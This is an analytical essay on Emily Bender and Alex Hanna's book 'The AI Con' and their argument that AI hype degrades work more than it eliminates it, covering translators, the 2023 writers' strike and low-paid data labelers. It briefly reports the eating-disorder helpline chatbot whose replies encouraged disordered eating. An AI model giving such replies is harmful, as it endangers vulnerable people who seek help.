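# Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna on AI, Work and Labor: The Argument of "The AI Con"

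## The book, the 2023 remarks to Congress and the word "automation"

In *The AI Con* (2025), linguist Emily M. Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna argue that technology companies and employers use inflated claims about artificial intelligence to devalue other people's work. They also write about medicine, art, science and government, but in the opening chapter they already accuse the industry of "threatening stable careers and replacing them with gig work", which is paid by the task or short contract and lacks the security of employment. They argue that AI mostly makes jobs worse and seldom eliminates them. Bender also spoke to members of Congress about AI twice in the autumn of 2023, before she and Hanna wrote the book.

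### The authors, the podcast and the book

Bender directs the computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington. Outside linguistics she is best known for "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and two others about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hanna worked on Google's Ethical AI team and is now director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Bender is a faculty affiliate there, according to DAIR's *Emily M. Bender*.

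Bender and Hanna met online in 2020. With Deb Raji and two other researchers, they wrote two academic papers, which Bender dates to 2020 and 2021 in her *Curriculum Vitae*. One surveys how machine-learning researchers build and use datasets, and the other criticizes the benchmarks the field uses to measure progress. So their doubts about what AI systems can do predate ChatGPT and began with how researchers test those systems.

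The podcast began in a group chat in April 2022, when Bender, Hanna, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell were debating how to answer long pieces of AI boosterism. Mitchell suggested running commentary in the manner of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters mock bad science-fiction films. A few months later Bender found a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google with an estimated reading time of an hour. She and Hanna went through it on a livestream, ran out of time, scheduled a second session and then a third, and kept going. They called the result *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. They were still making it in November 2026, when they released the episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026).

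Bender and Hanna's mockery and choice of targets are deliberate. In their episode *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (2023), Hanna calls the method "ridicule as praxis", and Bender concedes that the picture they paint is a bit pessimistic because their job is to go after the hype. Her caveat applies to the book too, since a collection of the worst examples can show that something happens but not how often.

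Bender and Hanna wrote the book in late 2024, at what they took to be the height of a bubble. Harper published it in the United States on May 13, 2025, and the Bodley Head published it in Britain nine days later. The third of its seven chapters, "Leisure for Me, Gig Work for Thee: AI Hype at Work", deals with jobs. The chapter's thesis, summed up in its title, is that leisure and insecure work go to different people. The pair have continued to address the subject since. Bender's list of her press work, *Media*, includes a joint article for the Japanese edition of *WIRED* in December 2025, headlined with the prediction that productivity gains from AI will prove an illusion.

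### Why they call "AI" a marketing term

Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term. They say that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that people who build or sell software use it when they stand to profit if buyers believe the product resembles a human being. Their example is the pocket calculator, which beats any person at arithmetic but which nobody sells as AI.

Bender (2026) writes in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal, written with three colleagues, for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The proposal covered programming languages, artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves, among other topics. McCarthy needed a name that would cover all of these and appeal to a funder, while keeping his distance from Norbert Wiener, whose neighboring field was called cybernetics.

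During the later lean years that researchers call an "AI winter", companies sold speech synthesis, machine translation and image processing without calling any of it AI. The label came back in the 2010s, after cheaper chips and plentiful web data had made deep learning (pattern matching at very large scale) practical. Bender and Hanna take this as evidence that use of the term depends on what attracts funding. It is decent evidence, and more telling than the earlier history, because companies renamed whole product categories when investors' tastes changed. But the technology had also changed, as Bender and Hanna acknowledge, and a term that began in a funding pitch can still describe things that work.

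The charge of incoherence holds up very well for some of the technologies grouped under "AI". Bender lists protein shape prediction, chess playing and face matching, and a buyer can learn nothing about the others from success at one. The charge has weakened for language, because a single model can translate, summarize and write computer code. Bender granted part of this on the podcast in December 2023, saying that large language models could translate and summarize, though they would get some of it wrong while sounding fluent, and that something smaller could probably do the job well.

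Bender and Hanna argue that if people imagine one "intelligence" drives both a chatbot and a photo-sharpening tool, they will more readily accept automation elsewhere, such as in deciding who gets social benefits. The same assumption may lead an employer impressed by a chatbot to buy a hiring program that nobody has tested.

### What they mean by hype

Bender and Hanna define hype as the aggrandizement of a person, thing or technique that "you, the consumer, absolutely need to buy or invest in" early or miss out. AI hype promotes a set of statistical methods from computer science in this way. Corporate managers hear that competitors will overtake them, programmers that they will miss their deadlines, students that they won't get hired, and consumers that they will look backward or lose their jobs to a machine.

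Bender and Hanna add that AI hype, unlike ordinary sales talk, ties a product to an old cultural fantasy of machines with minds. The frightening version of that fantasy also helps sell AI. They open the book with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. Bender and Hanna think such talk makes AI's builders look powerful and draws attention away from people whom automated systems are already harming.

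Calling a claim hype under this definition identifies who gains from it, but showing how much of the claim is false takes separate evidence. A salesman can exaggerate, hurry the customer and profit from the sale, and the machine may still do much of what he promised.

### Five kinds of automation

Bender and Hanna would rather talk about automation, meaning that a machine does a task that people did, and ask exactly which task. They sort the technologies that companies sell as AI into five groups:

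- Decision making: software that helps set bail, approve loans, screen résumés or allocate social benefits.
- Classification: software that sorts inputs, whether it finds the pictures of Grandma in a photo library or matches a frame of security footage to a driver's license photo.
- Recommendation: software that chooses what to show a person next, as in social media feeds and Netflix suggestions.
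- Transcription and translation: software that turns information from one format into another, such as speech into text or one language into another.
- Text and image generation: systems like ChatGPT, Gemini and DALL-E, which Bender and Hanna call "synthetic media machines".

The groups overlap, since a chatbot that translates belongs in at least two of them, but the list still serves Bender and Hanna's purpose. Each entry names a task, and people such as loan officers, court interpreters and illustrators used to do most of the tasks for pay. The verb "automate" also calls for a person as its subject, whereas "AI" can be the subject of a sentence on its own, as in "AI will take your job".

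### The September 2023 roundtable

On September 28, 2023, Bender gave opening remarks at a virtual roundtable called "AI in the Workplace: New Crisis or Longstanding Challenge". Her list of presentations, *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs*, gives the title and date and names Representative Bobby Scott as the convener. Scott, a Virginia Democrat, was the ranking member (the senior minority member) of the House committee responsible for education and labor.

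House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Scott Hosted a Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2023) includes Scott's own remarks from that day. He defined AI as a machine's ability to perform functions "we associate with human minds", which is just the kind of definition Bender objects to. His view of what AI would mean for workers was much closer to hers. He said workers might fear a race to the bottom on wages, benefits and conditions, but their well-being had never been outside human control and depended largely on policy choices. He recalled that the committee had held hearings on the future of work in the 116th Congress, which sat in 2019 and 2020, well before ChatGPT. The risks he named included lost jobs, invasions of privacy, obstacles to union organizing and unequal effects on women, older people, people of color and people with disabilities.

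Scott described the elimination of jobs as "even worse" than the race to the bottom. Bender and Hanna focus more on bad jobs than on lost ones. The two views are compatible, since losing a job can hurt a worker more than ending up in a worse one, even though it is less likely.

Bender's list also includes a recording of a later committee session in which Representative Mark DeSaulnier cites *The AI Con*.

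### The October 2023 testimony

Twenty days after the roundtable, Bender testified at a formal hearing, "Balancing Knowledge and Governance: Foundations for Effective Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence". The House Science Committee's subcommittees on oversight and investigations and on research and technology held it jointly. Bender (2023), in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, begins with advice that she and Hanna later repeated in the book, which is to talk about "automation" instead of "artificial intelligence" because the latter term confuses the discussion. She then lists seven questions that this change of word makes easier to ask. The table paraphrases them and applies them to software that ranks résumés, a use she mentions, with illustrative answers.

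| Bender's question | Applied to résumé screening |
|---|---|
| What task does the machine take over? | Reading and sorting applications, which recruiters used to do |
| Who automates it, and why? | An employer who wants to spend less staff time on hiring |
| Who benefits? | The employer and the software vendor |
| How well does it work in this use? | Unknown until someone tests it on this employer's vacancies |
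| Whom does it harm, and what recourse do they need? | Good applicants with low scores, who need a person to look again |
| Who is accountable for it? | The employer, the vendor or both |
| Which existing rules already apply? | Laws against discrimination in hiring |

Only the fourth of Bender's seven questions is about the machine. The other six are about people and organizations, and in a workplace the answers often involve the employer. Bender's list turns "Will AI replace recruiters?" from a request for a forecast into a question about whether a particular company has decided to manage with fewer recruiters, what it saves, and who bears the consequences of mistakes. A union can bargain over such a decision, and a legislature can regulate it.

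Bender applies the same argument to talk of malevolent thinking machines, which she calls a deflection because it places the potential for harm in the technology and not in people's choices. On the podcast two months later, she suggested replacing "threats from AI" with "threats from corporations doing massive data processing", which is wordier but names the corporations.

But that fourth question can undermine the other six. If the software does the work about as well as a recruiter at a tenth of the cost, an employer who declines to buy it may lose business to one who does, and "the employer chose this" is then a weaker explanation. Bender and Hanna count the warning that competitors will take a manager's business as typical hype. Whether it is only hype depends on how well the automation works.

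In 2023, Bender told the subcommittees that ChatGPT's only task was to produce a likely next word over and over, according to patterns in its training text, and that any sense in the output came from the reader. She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives canned answers and whose owners soon learn to ask it only yes-or-no questions. The comparison explains well why fluent text makes people imagine a mind behind it, but it is a poor guide to what such a system can do in a job, because an employer can check whether a translation is accurate or a program runs without settling whether the machine understands anything. Her description also left out a stage of ChatGPT's training in which people rated sample answers and OpenAI adjusted the model toward the answers the raters preferred.

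Bender's testimony lists six types of automation, one more than the book. The additional type is software that gives access to human labor through an application programming interface, the set of commands by which one program calls on another. Her examples are Uber, Lyft and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where companies post small tasks for people to do online. Such an interface, she writes, lets outsiders treat human labor "almost as software components". This type is an odd item on the list, and probably the most useful one for the argument about work. An Uber driver still drives the car, but the company has automated the dispatcher's job and much of the supervision, which makes workers easier to summon and to drop.

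The same concern appears among the seven harms that Bender calls real and present rather than imagined. Others include discrimination in areas such as employment, surveillance of people at work, and exploitation of the workers who label data and screen out abusive material for these systems. The last harm on her list is the use of automation "to replace skilled jobs with deskilled, precarious gigwork". Deskilling means reorganizing a job so that it needs less skill and leaves the worker with less control. Her only source for this item is *Ghost Work*, a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri about people who do piecework through online platforms. The book is good evidence that such work exists, but it came out three years before ChatGPT, so it could not show that generative systems were turning skilled jobs into gigs. Bender gave the subcommittees no figures for how many jobs had changed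 in this way.

Her remedies start with transparency. People should always know when they are looking at synthetic media and when automated pattern matching has played a part in a decision about them. Developers should disclose what data they trained a system on and how well it performs. She also wants a person, corporation or other organization to be clearly accountable for any harm the output causes, because a computer program cannot take responsibility. People harmed by an automated system should have recourse, since such systems spread harm widely and cannot use discretion. Finally, she asks for national funding for humanities and social science research on how technology affects society.

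These measures would help the job applicant in the table, who could learn that software had rejected her and find someone to complain to. They would do much less for a translator whose agency now pays her a lower rate to correct machine output, because she already knows about the machine and who cut her rate. None of the measures addresses pay, job security or collective bargaining, perhaps because labor law belongs to Scott's committee, not the Science Committee. When Bender and Hanna reviewed the year's hearings that December, Bender put labor rights first among the things she wanted policymakers to protect.

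## The claim that AI will make jobs worse, not take them

In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Bender and Hanna, Hanna summarized the argument about work to Hendrix (2025) by saying that AI is not going to take your job but "will make your job shittier". GeekWire quotes a version with "likely" in it. The slogan covers at least four things that can happen to a worker, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

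### Displacement, deskilling, devaluation and gig work

Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine now does the work. The language-learning app Duolingo became a prominent example in early 2024, when it cut translators who had worked on some of its less popular courses. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) recounts that the headlines seemed to confirm that an AI jobs apocalypse had begun.

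Bender warned Congress about deskilling in 2023. It has since happened to Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech. He used to write the Czech himself, but agencies now want him to correct a machine's version. In *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times newsletter from mid-2026, he calls the remaining work "boring and bland and lifeless".

Devaluation means treating work as worth less pay or credit, whether or not it has become easier. Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, quotes a copywriter who went from feeling valued to being "relegated to someone who edits AI". The journalist Brian Merchant collected that story and 11 others for his series *AI Killed My Job*. A series with that title will attract people with bad news, so we can't tell from it how common the experience is.

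In her 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender cites Mercor as an example of gig work. The start-up supplies AI companies with doctors, lawyers, physicists and software engineers who label data by the gig. Investors valued it at $10 billion in late 2025. Mercor shows that there is a market for professional piecework, but not that any of these workers had lost salaried jobs before joining.

Hanna combined several of these in a remark to *Business Insider* in October 2024, which the website of The AI Con reproduces. In her near-term dystopia, employers believe what vendors promise about AI tools, dismiss their full-time staff and then "hire them back at a reduced rate". But in Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025), she says the company may instead find "someone else in the supply chain" to do the work. The first worker has then lost the job for good, even though no machine is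 doing it.

### An ambiguity about lost jobs

Bender and Hanna accept that good jobs disappear. In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain*, a 2025 summary of the book, they write that the threat of image and text generators has drastically reduced opportunities for graphic designers, video game artists and journalists. Yet they write this under a heading in which they promise that AI is not going to take your job, a claim that an illustrator who can't find work might dispute.

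Bender and Hanna argue that people, not machines, still do the work, but for less money and with less security. This claim is about tasks and leaves open how many people will have jobs.

Sympathetic readers have noticed that the slogan leaves out job losses. ZNetwork's review says the book is about both worse working conditions and the elimination of jobs. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *What to Fear with AI* (2026) agrees with Bender and Hanna that the hype is absurd, but objects that the people pushing AI openly intend to throw millions out of work. They may not be able to do so, but the objection is fair against anyone who takes the slogan as reassurance.

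The argument behind the slogan has four steps:

1. AI systems cannot do the whole of the jobs that companies sell them as replacing.
2. Employers can nevertheless use the claim that they can to cut staff or bargain down pay.
3. People then have to repair the output, and employers class the repair as lesser work.
4. The usual result is therefore worse jobs, and only occasionally no jobs.

### Whether the machine can do the whole job

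Bender and Hanna doubt that AI can replace professionals because a text generator imitates the wording of expert work without the thought that went into it. In an August 2023 article for Tech Policy Press, "'AI' Hurts Consumers and Workers — and Isn't Intelligent", they cited the US National Eating Disorders Association, which fired its helpline workers and tried to replace them with a chatbot, then shut the bot down after its replies encouraged disordered eating.

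Hanna told Hendrix about a smaller failure in 2025. Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had proposed a fix for a count that was off by one in .NET, the company's own programming framework. The fix added a check for the error without correcting its cause, and a human maintainer then had to get Copilot to write tests. Hanna called this an anecdote, and it is already out of date. Arguments that depend on what AI can't do need frequent updating. By mid-2026, according to the Financial Times, experienced developers were leaving most or all of their hand coding to AI agents.

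A deeper objection, which would hold even if the list never changed, is that an employer can cut jobs without fully automating any of them. Suppose software does three-quarters of the work in each of four identical jobs. It can't fully replace any of the four workers, but the remaining work fills only one job, so the employer can cut the other three. Partial automation protects jobs only where the employer can't pool the remaining work. Subtitle corrections can be pooled because they can go to anybody, but a court interpreter has to be in a particular room at a particular hour.

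### How an inflated claim can cut pay

Bender and Hanna think AI tools can do damage without being good. In their summary, they write that image and text generators cannot adequately do professionals' work but perform "well enough for careers to be cut short". Computer Weekly's *The big lie of artificial intelligence* quotes the book's chapter on jobs, which describes automation as "wielded as a cudgel against workers". This works only if workers have no better offer and customers accept lower quality or don't notice it. Employers may also sincerely believe in the tools, as the eating disorders association seems to have believed in its chatbot. Its helpline staff lost their jobs before anyone found out how the chatbot behaved.

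An economist would object that if the machine can't do the work, a company that dismisses its writers will put out bad scripts and lose business to a competitor that kept its own. Workers who understand this can refuse the pay cut. The first two steps are therefore in tension, because a worse tool makes the threat of replacement less credible.

I find no full answer to this in Bender and Hanna's public statements, but two things weaken it.

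A bluff only has to work until the lower rate becomes normal. Many buyers also can't judge the quality of what they are getting, since a person who needs a translation usually can't read one of the two languages. The tactic should work best with a tool whose output looks acceptable at a glance but still needs fixing.

A plan to replace workers with AI can also fail. Bender and Hanna's references for Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *My Tech Workers Have Unionized* (2026) included a Reuters investigation of how Mark Zuckerberg's plan to replace Meta staff with AI "imploded". That outcome fits their doubts about the technology, but it also suggests that believing the hype can hurt an employer.

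### The 2023 writers' strike

Fixing AI output makes a job worse only if the pay falls by more than the effort. If correcting a draft takes half as long as writing one, half the fee gives the writer the same hourly pay. Hollywood's writers expected their pay to fall by more than their effort.

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, struck against the studios for 148 days over AI, streaming pay and other matters. John Lopez of the Guild's AI working group noted that a studio could have a chatbot draft a script and then hire a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate, which is much lower than the rate for an original script. Bender and Hanna cite Lopez's point in support of the strikers, who, they write, did not want to become "babysitters for chatbots".

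A studio could also call the machine's draft "source material", as if it were a novel, and hire a writer to adapt it on worse terms. Understanding AI's *Hollywood writers strike to keep AI out of their industry* quotes the screenwriter John August's reply that the draft is no more source material than a Wikipedia article is. Some strikers also feared being replaced. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* describes a writer, Tolli, who worried that studios would do without writers and destroy the career ladder he was climbing.

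The studios rejected the Guild's AI proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead. They told TIME that the subject needed "a lot more discussion". By August they were promising that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The Guild rejected that offer too. The table compares the Guild's original demands, as Loyola Marymount University reported them, with the final terms on the Guild's *Know Your Rights* page.

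| What the Guild demanded | What the 2023 contract provides |
|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite literary material | AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as literary material |
| AI output can't serve as source material | Unpublished AI text that a company gives a writer is not source material and can't reduce the writer's pay or credit |
| Studios can't train AI on writers' work | The Guild reserves the right to argue that the contract or other law prohibits this |

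The contract also bars companies from requiring writers to use AI and obliges them to disclose any AI material they give writers. Writers may use AI if the company consents.

Studios can still generate scripts with AI, as VICE notes in the headline *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. But they can't hand a writer an AI screenplay and pay a rewrite fee, because the contract treats that writer as the screenplay's first writer. The contract changes the pay for fixing the draft, but not the draft or the work itself. This strongly supports Bender and Hanna's view that the pay for repair work depends on bargaining power as well as on technology.

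The WGA example is weaker support for the claim that AI makes jobs worse, because the writers were trying to prevent a practice they feared. The AI terms also don't require a studio to hire a writer, so a rule about pay for an assignment is little help to writers without one. The WGA's summary of its 2026 contract mentions an "industry contraction" that has reduced the number of jobs, but does not attribute the contraction to AI.

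Members ratified that contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA (2026). It keeps the AI protections until May 2030 and requires companies to notify the Guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers, but the contract doesn't guarantee any. The contract also sets a higher minimum for "page one" rewrites, in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. In the first year, that minimum is $57,500 for a high-budget feature. The Guild doesn't present this as an AI measure, but the higher minimum reflects how much work a rewrite can be.

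### Translators and post-editing

Freelance translators had no such contract. In post-editing, an agency runs a text through translation software and pays a freelancer to correct the result, at a lower rate because correcting is supposed to be quicker. Čermoch told the Financial Times that one big subtitling agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator, who handles legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

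Whether such cuts devalue the work depends on speed. At $1.50 a minute, Čermoch would have to get through more than three times as much video to earn what he did before. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping* took a fairly hopeful view in 2023. Services that combined a machine draft with human checking cost about 40 percent less than conventional translation, customers ordered more, and translators earned less per word but translated more words per hour. If a translator's rate fell by 40 percent, she would need to work about 1.7 times as fast to earn the same, which sounds possible with a good draft.

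The translators in the *Financial Times* disagree. Mark Rawson, who works between Chinese and English in Taiwan, says he has to read the original and the machine's version side by side and question both. He calls this "two or three times harder than pure translation work", for half the pay. Bender likewise writes that post-editing pays less but is not correspondingly easier. The interviews include no timings and cover only a few people, who have good reason to dislike the change. But they do explain how translators lose pay: the new rate is based on a quick check, so a translator who checks thoroughly earns less per hour.

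In *Digitalisation, neo-Taylorism and translation*, Baumgarten and Bourgadel connect post-editing with Taylorism, the early 20th-century system of management that broke skilled work into timed routines. The comparison fits Čermoch's account better than Rawson's. If Rawson is right, doing the job well takes as much skill as ever, but agencies have stopped paying for it. Many experienced translators now refuse post-editing, and less skilled people are replacing them.

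### Worse jobs or fewer jobs

Čermoch's figures also show that the same cut in rates can lead to worse jobs or fewer jobs. If ten subtitlers share 100 hours of video, they earn $30,000 between them at $5 a minute and $9,000 at $1.50. All ten could stay, each on 30 percent of their old income, or three could stay and earn what they used to by working more than three times as fast, while seven leave. The agency saves $21,000 either way. Bender and Hanna's conclusion holds only if repair work continues to employ roughly as many people as the original work did, which requires slow repairs or a big rise in demand.

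Translators' pay and employment have both suffered. The *Financial Times* newsletter reports that their share of American employment has fallen almost 20 percent from its peak and their typical wages are now consistently below the national average for the first time. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

Translators' trouble started much earlier. Growth in their numbers almost stopped around 2010, as Google Translate became popular, and their relative pay began to fall at about the same time. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) found that translator employment declined in parts of the United States where more people adopted Google Translate. Bender and Hanna's argument explains well how an inferior tool could lower a profession's pay over many years, but it explains the falling number of translators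 less well.

The work of correcting AI output may also be temporary. The same newsletter reports that more companies are beginning to drop post-editors because they are now satisfied with raw machine translation. Jobs correcting errors last only as long as customers care about the errors, which is the most serious objection to the claim that AI usually leaves people with worse jobs.

Programmers are a different kind of exception. The *Financial Times* reports that AI has made experienced developers' work more human in some ways, giving them more time for judgment and for coordinating people. According to the paper, AI took over the routine part of programming and left the creative part, but did the reverse in translation. Lawyers, Guns & Money, however, quotes a report of "work intensification" among some developers, in which AI takes the simpler tasks and people spend the day on harder ones.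 Beginners also used to learn by doing the routine tasks. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) argues that AI is already hurting young white-collar workers. If senior programmers get better jobs while junior ones get none, the claim that AI will make jobs worse rather than take them is wrong for both groups.

### Unions and refusal

In their August 2023 article, Bender and Hanna asked policymakers to close gaps in existing law, guided by the harms already identified, including harms to workers, and asked businesses not to succumb to the hype. By 2025 Hanna was describing the effort to educate policymakers as "really awful", and she and Bender were emphasizing organized workers more. Bender told Hendrix that laws protecting labor and the right to organize are an important kind of AI regulation, which she had not included among the remedies in her 2023 testimony.

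Hanna also cites unions outside Hollywood. Those at the publisher Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, and at the legal news service Law360 have won contract terms on generative AI, and a public service union in Pennsylvania has set up a technology committee. Bender and Hanna also endorse what they call industrial sabotage, such as artists using the programs Glaze and Nightshade to keep image generators from being trained on their pictures.

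Hanna now leads a project at DAIR called the Luddite Lab, named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026) quotes her as saying that AI is "leveraged as a cudgel against the working class". In the podcast episode on tech workers the same month, she and Bender discussed organizing among people whose employers push AI tools into their jobs.

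They also urge individuals to refuse to use AI. Bender and Hanna argue that vendors call chatbots "here to stay" so that people will give up their say in the matter, and that each refusal shows they still have one. Refusing alone has limits, however. When experienced translators turn down post-editing, agencies give the work to someone else at the new rate. A Hollywood writer can refuse to use ChatGPT at much less risk, because the contract forbids the company from requiring it.

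Many unions don't want to refuse AI altogether. The Ringer (2023) reported that the Writers Guild sought to preserve its members' right to use AI as a tool. The lead negotiator for the actors' union said, "We're not here to block AI." Project Syndicate's *The Hollywood Writers’ AI Fight Is Everyone’s Fight* backed the strikers, arguing that AI could help workers and spread prosperity if workers had a say in its use. But *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some union leaders who embrace AI face objections from their own members.

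Hanna acknowledged to Hendrix that few American workers belong to unions and that organizing across borders is very hard when labor conditions differ so much between countries. She was talking about data workers, but freelance translators face a similar problem, because if a Czech subtitler refuses $1.50 a minute, the agency can try the next one on its list.

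## The hidden human work in AI systems

The data workers Hanna had in mind collect, label and rate the material companies use to build and correct AI systems. In *The AI Con*, she and Bender sum up these workers' importance with the line "AI is always people". Bender returns to the line in her 2026 encyclopedia article, where she argues that anyone selling AI has a reason to hide these people, because customers will then credit their work to the machine's intelligence or the company's engineering. She finds their work at every stage of a system, from the text and pictures it starts with to the finished service, which people may monitor or even run by hand.

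Taken literally, the line is true of any machine. It becomes an argument about labor once we know who does the work, when they do it, and on what terms.

### Unpaid writing, pictures and clicks

Companies building large language models in the early 2020s took much of their training text from the web and from libraries of pirated books, and the makers of image generators did the same with artists' pictures. Bender counts this as taking people's labor without paying for it. It is labor in a looser sense than labeling is, because a novelist whose book turns up in a pirated library wrote it for readers and may have earned royalties. The novelist's complaint is about property and competition from whatever the company builds.

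Website visitors do some of the hidden work behind AI systems when they solve CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that ask them to read a distorted word or pick out pictures to prove they are human. The puzzles keep out spam, but Google has also used the answers as labels to train software that reads scanned text and software that interprets images for driverless cars. Luis von Ahn, who helped invent CAPTCHAs, told Google employees in 2006 that unproductive moments wasted "human cycles" that could be solving problems in computing. He also designed games whose players label data for fun. Chatbot Arena, a more recent site, gives people free access to leading chatbots and collects their ratings of the answers.

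A puzzle takes each visitor a few seconds, and many people enjoy the games. Williams and Miceli (2023) describe a harsher case in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*. To get the job, Amazon's delivery drivers must sign consent forms for cameras in their vans, and the footage helps train the same software that monitors them. Adrienne Williams used to be one of those drivers. Unlike a visitor who can leave a website, a driver who objects to the camera has to find other work.

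### ImageNet and Mechanical Turk

Paid labeling at very large scale began with images. In 2009 Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and their collaborators released ImageNet, then the largest collection of labeled images. They took the images from the internet and hired people to label them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon advertised as "artificial artificial intelligence". Williams, Miceli and Gebru explain in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* that a million images are too many for a university laboratory to label, but the platform let a thousand strangers label a thousand each, sometimes for a few cents a task. In 2010, computer scientists writing about Mechanical Turk described using people as "a function call", the line of code a program uses to request a result.

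Hanna co-wrote a history of ImageNet, published in 2021, that Bender draws on. She and her co-authors argue that the project needed workers because they were human, yet treated them as interchangeable and assumed that everyone sees the same thing in a picture. This criticism is stronger for labels that people are more likely to dispute. Most people will agree on whether a picture shows a cat, but they may disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and a dataset that records only one answer hides the disagreement.

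In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat every rival by a wide margin in a contest based on ImageNet, a dataset whose images people had labeled for low pay, and deep learning moved into the mainstream. That cheap labeling helped produce a system that worked, and it was one of the conditions for the present boom.

### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

Bender writes that data work makes up about 80 percent of the effort of creating a machine-learning product. She cites the *AI Data Engineering Lifecycle Checklist* (2020), a white paper by the research firm Cognilytica, hosted on the website of the data-software company Cloudera. Cognilytica says that data preparation and engineering take over 80 percent of the time in most AI projects, basing this figure on "interactions with a large number of end-user enterprises", agencies and other organizations.

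So the figure measures time at organizations that were building or adopting AI for their own use. It also covers much more than labeling. Cognilytica's list of data engineering tasks includes copying records out of old systems, deleting duplicates, controlling access and deploying finished models. Salaried engineers at a bank or a retailer do a lot of this work. The figure predates ChatGPT, and a language model does most of its initial learning from unlabeled text.

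The 80 percent figure is reasonable evidence that work on data takes up most of the time in an ordinary corporate project. We can't infer from it what share of the work behind a modern chatbot falls to badly paid labelers, which Cognilytica didn't try to measure.

### Pay and conditions in Kenya and elsewhere

The better evidence on pay comes from investigations and from people who have worked with labelers. Williams, Miceli and Gebru reported in October 2022 that some labelers earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. All three worked with Hanna at DAIR, so they are not independent of her, but Miceli had also done research alongside data workers in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina. The following year, Williams and Miceli compared the pay of two groups whose work had gone into ChatGPT. Contractors in the United States made $15 an hour, while workers in Kenya made less than $2. The Kenyans'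 work included sorting graphic material about child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture.

Companies that commission such work often answer that $2 an hour is fair in Kenya and that higher pay would disrupt the local economy. Lower living costs explain part of the pay gap. But Williams and Miceli reply that the workers earn barely enough to survive and can't save for their children's education, and a low cost of living doesn't make reading descriptions of torture less distressing.

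Content moderators, who view harmful posts and remove or label them, face similar material on social media. Their decisions also train the software that is supposed to take over some of the job. In Kenya, Meta hired moderators through the contractor Sama, which used monitoring software to make sure they judged each video within 50 seconds, however long or disturbing it was. Some feared losing their jobs after a few violations. Williams and colleagues link the work to anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

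Better rules in one country may push the jobs to another. Graham (2024), in *The Hidden Human Cost of AI*, describes labeling as standardized work that a company can shift from Kenya to India, and from India to the Philippines, whenever costs rise, so regulators there have to choose between bad jobs and no jobs. He expects rules in rich countries to be more effective, because few AI companies will give up customers in the European Union to avoid responsibility for their suppliers. His Fairwork project scores companies out of ten on working conditions. By mid-2024 it had rated almost 700 companies in 38 countries, and he says many made improvements to raise their scores.

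By 2026 investigators were also asking what the work was for. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Uber for Military Surveillance* (2026), the reporter Niamh McIntyre told Bender and Hanna about Somali speakers who did language work for Appen, a data-labeling company. Appen found it hard to pay people in Somalia, so it recruited in Kenya, where many of the workers were refugees or the children of refugees. McIntyre found that Appen had sold Somali datasets to American military units, including one that upgrades a spy plane. The workers, some of whom lived in refugee camps, did not know they were helping a foreign military that was active in the war in their home country.

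Higher pay wouldn't solve that problem, because people can't refuse a client whose name they don't know. The Kenyan pay figures are three or four years old and may not match current rates.

### Doctors and lawyers by the gig

Data work has also expanded from tasks almost any adult can do, such as labeling pictures of cats, to tasks that require specialists, such as physicians who can judge a chatbot's answers about drug interactions. Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with such specialists, had annualized revenue of $500 million by late 2025.

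This is a fair objection to Bender's account, in which data work is typically very badly paid, since nobody will recruit American lawyers at $2 an hour. She nevertheless includes Mercor's specialists when she writes of "devalued, gigified, precarious labor". Their work is gigified and precarious, because one gig doesn't guarantee another, but "devalued" is doubtful for workers whose scarce knowledge gives them some say over their pay.

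Her complaint that the brokers get rich is also hard to assess from Mercor's revenue, because the $500 million includes whatever it pays its specialists. But Mercor is good evidence for "AI is always people", because AI companies were still spending heavily on human judgment sixteen years after ImageNet, when their systems were far more capable.

### Fauxtomation and the "Just Walk Out" shops

The writer Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" for supposedly automatic services that depend on hidden workers. In Madagascar, researchers found people watching security footage day and night for customers who had bought "smart" cameras. Bender's own examples include a supposed AI software engineering service that relied on human engineers in India.

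These cases differ from ImageNet in when the people do their work. A simple test is to imagine that they all went home.

| What the people do | If they all went home | Example |
|---|---|---|
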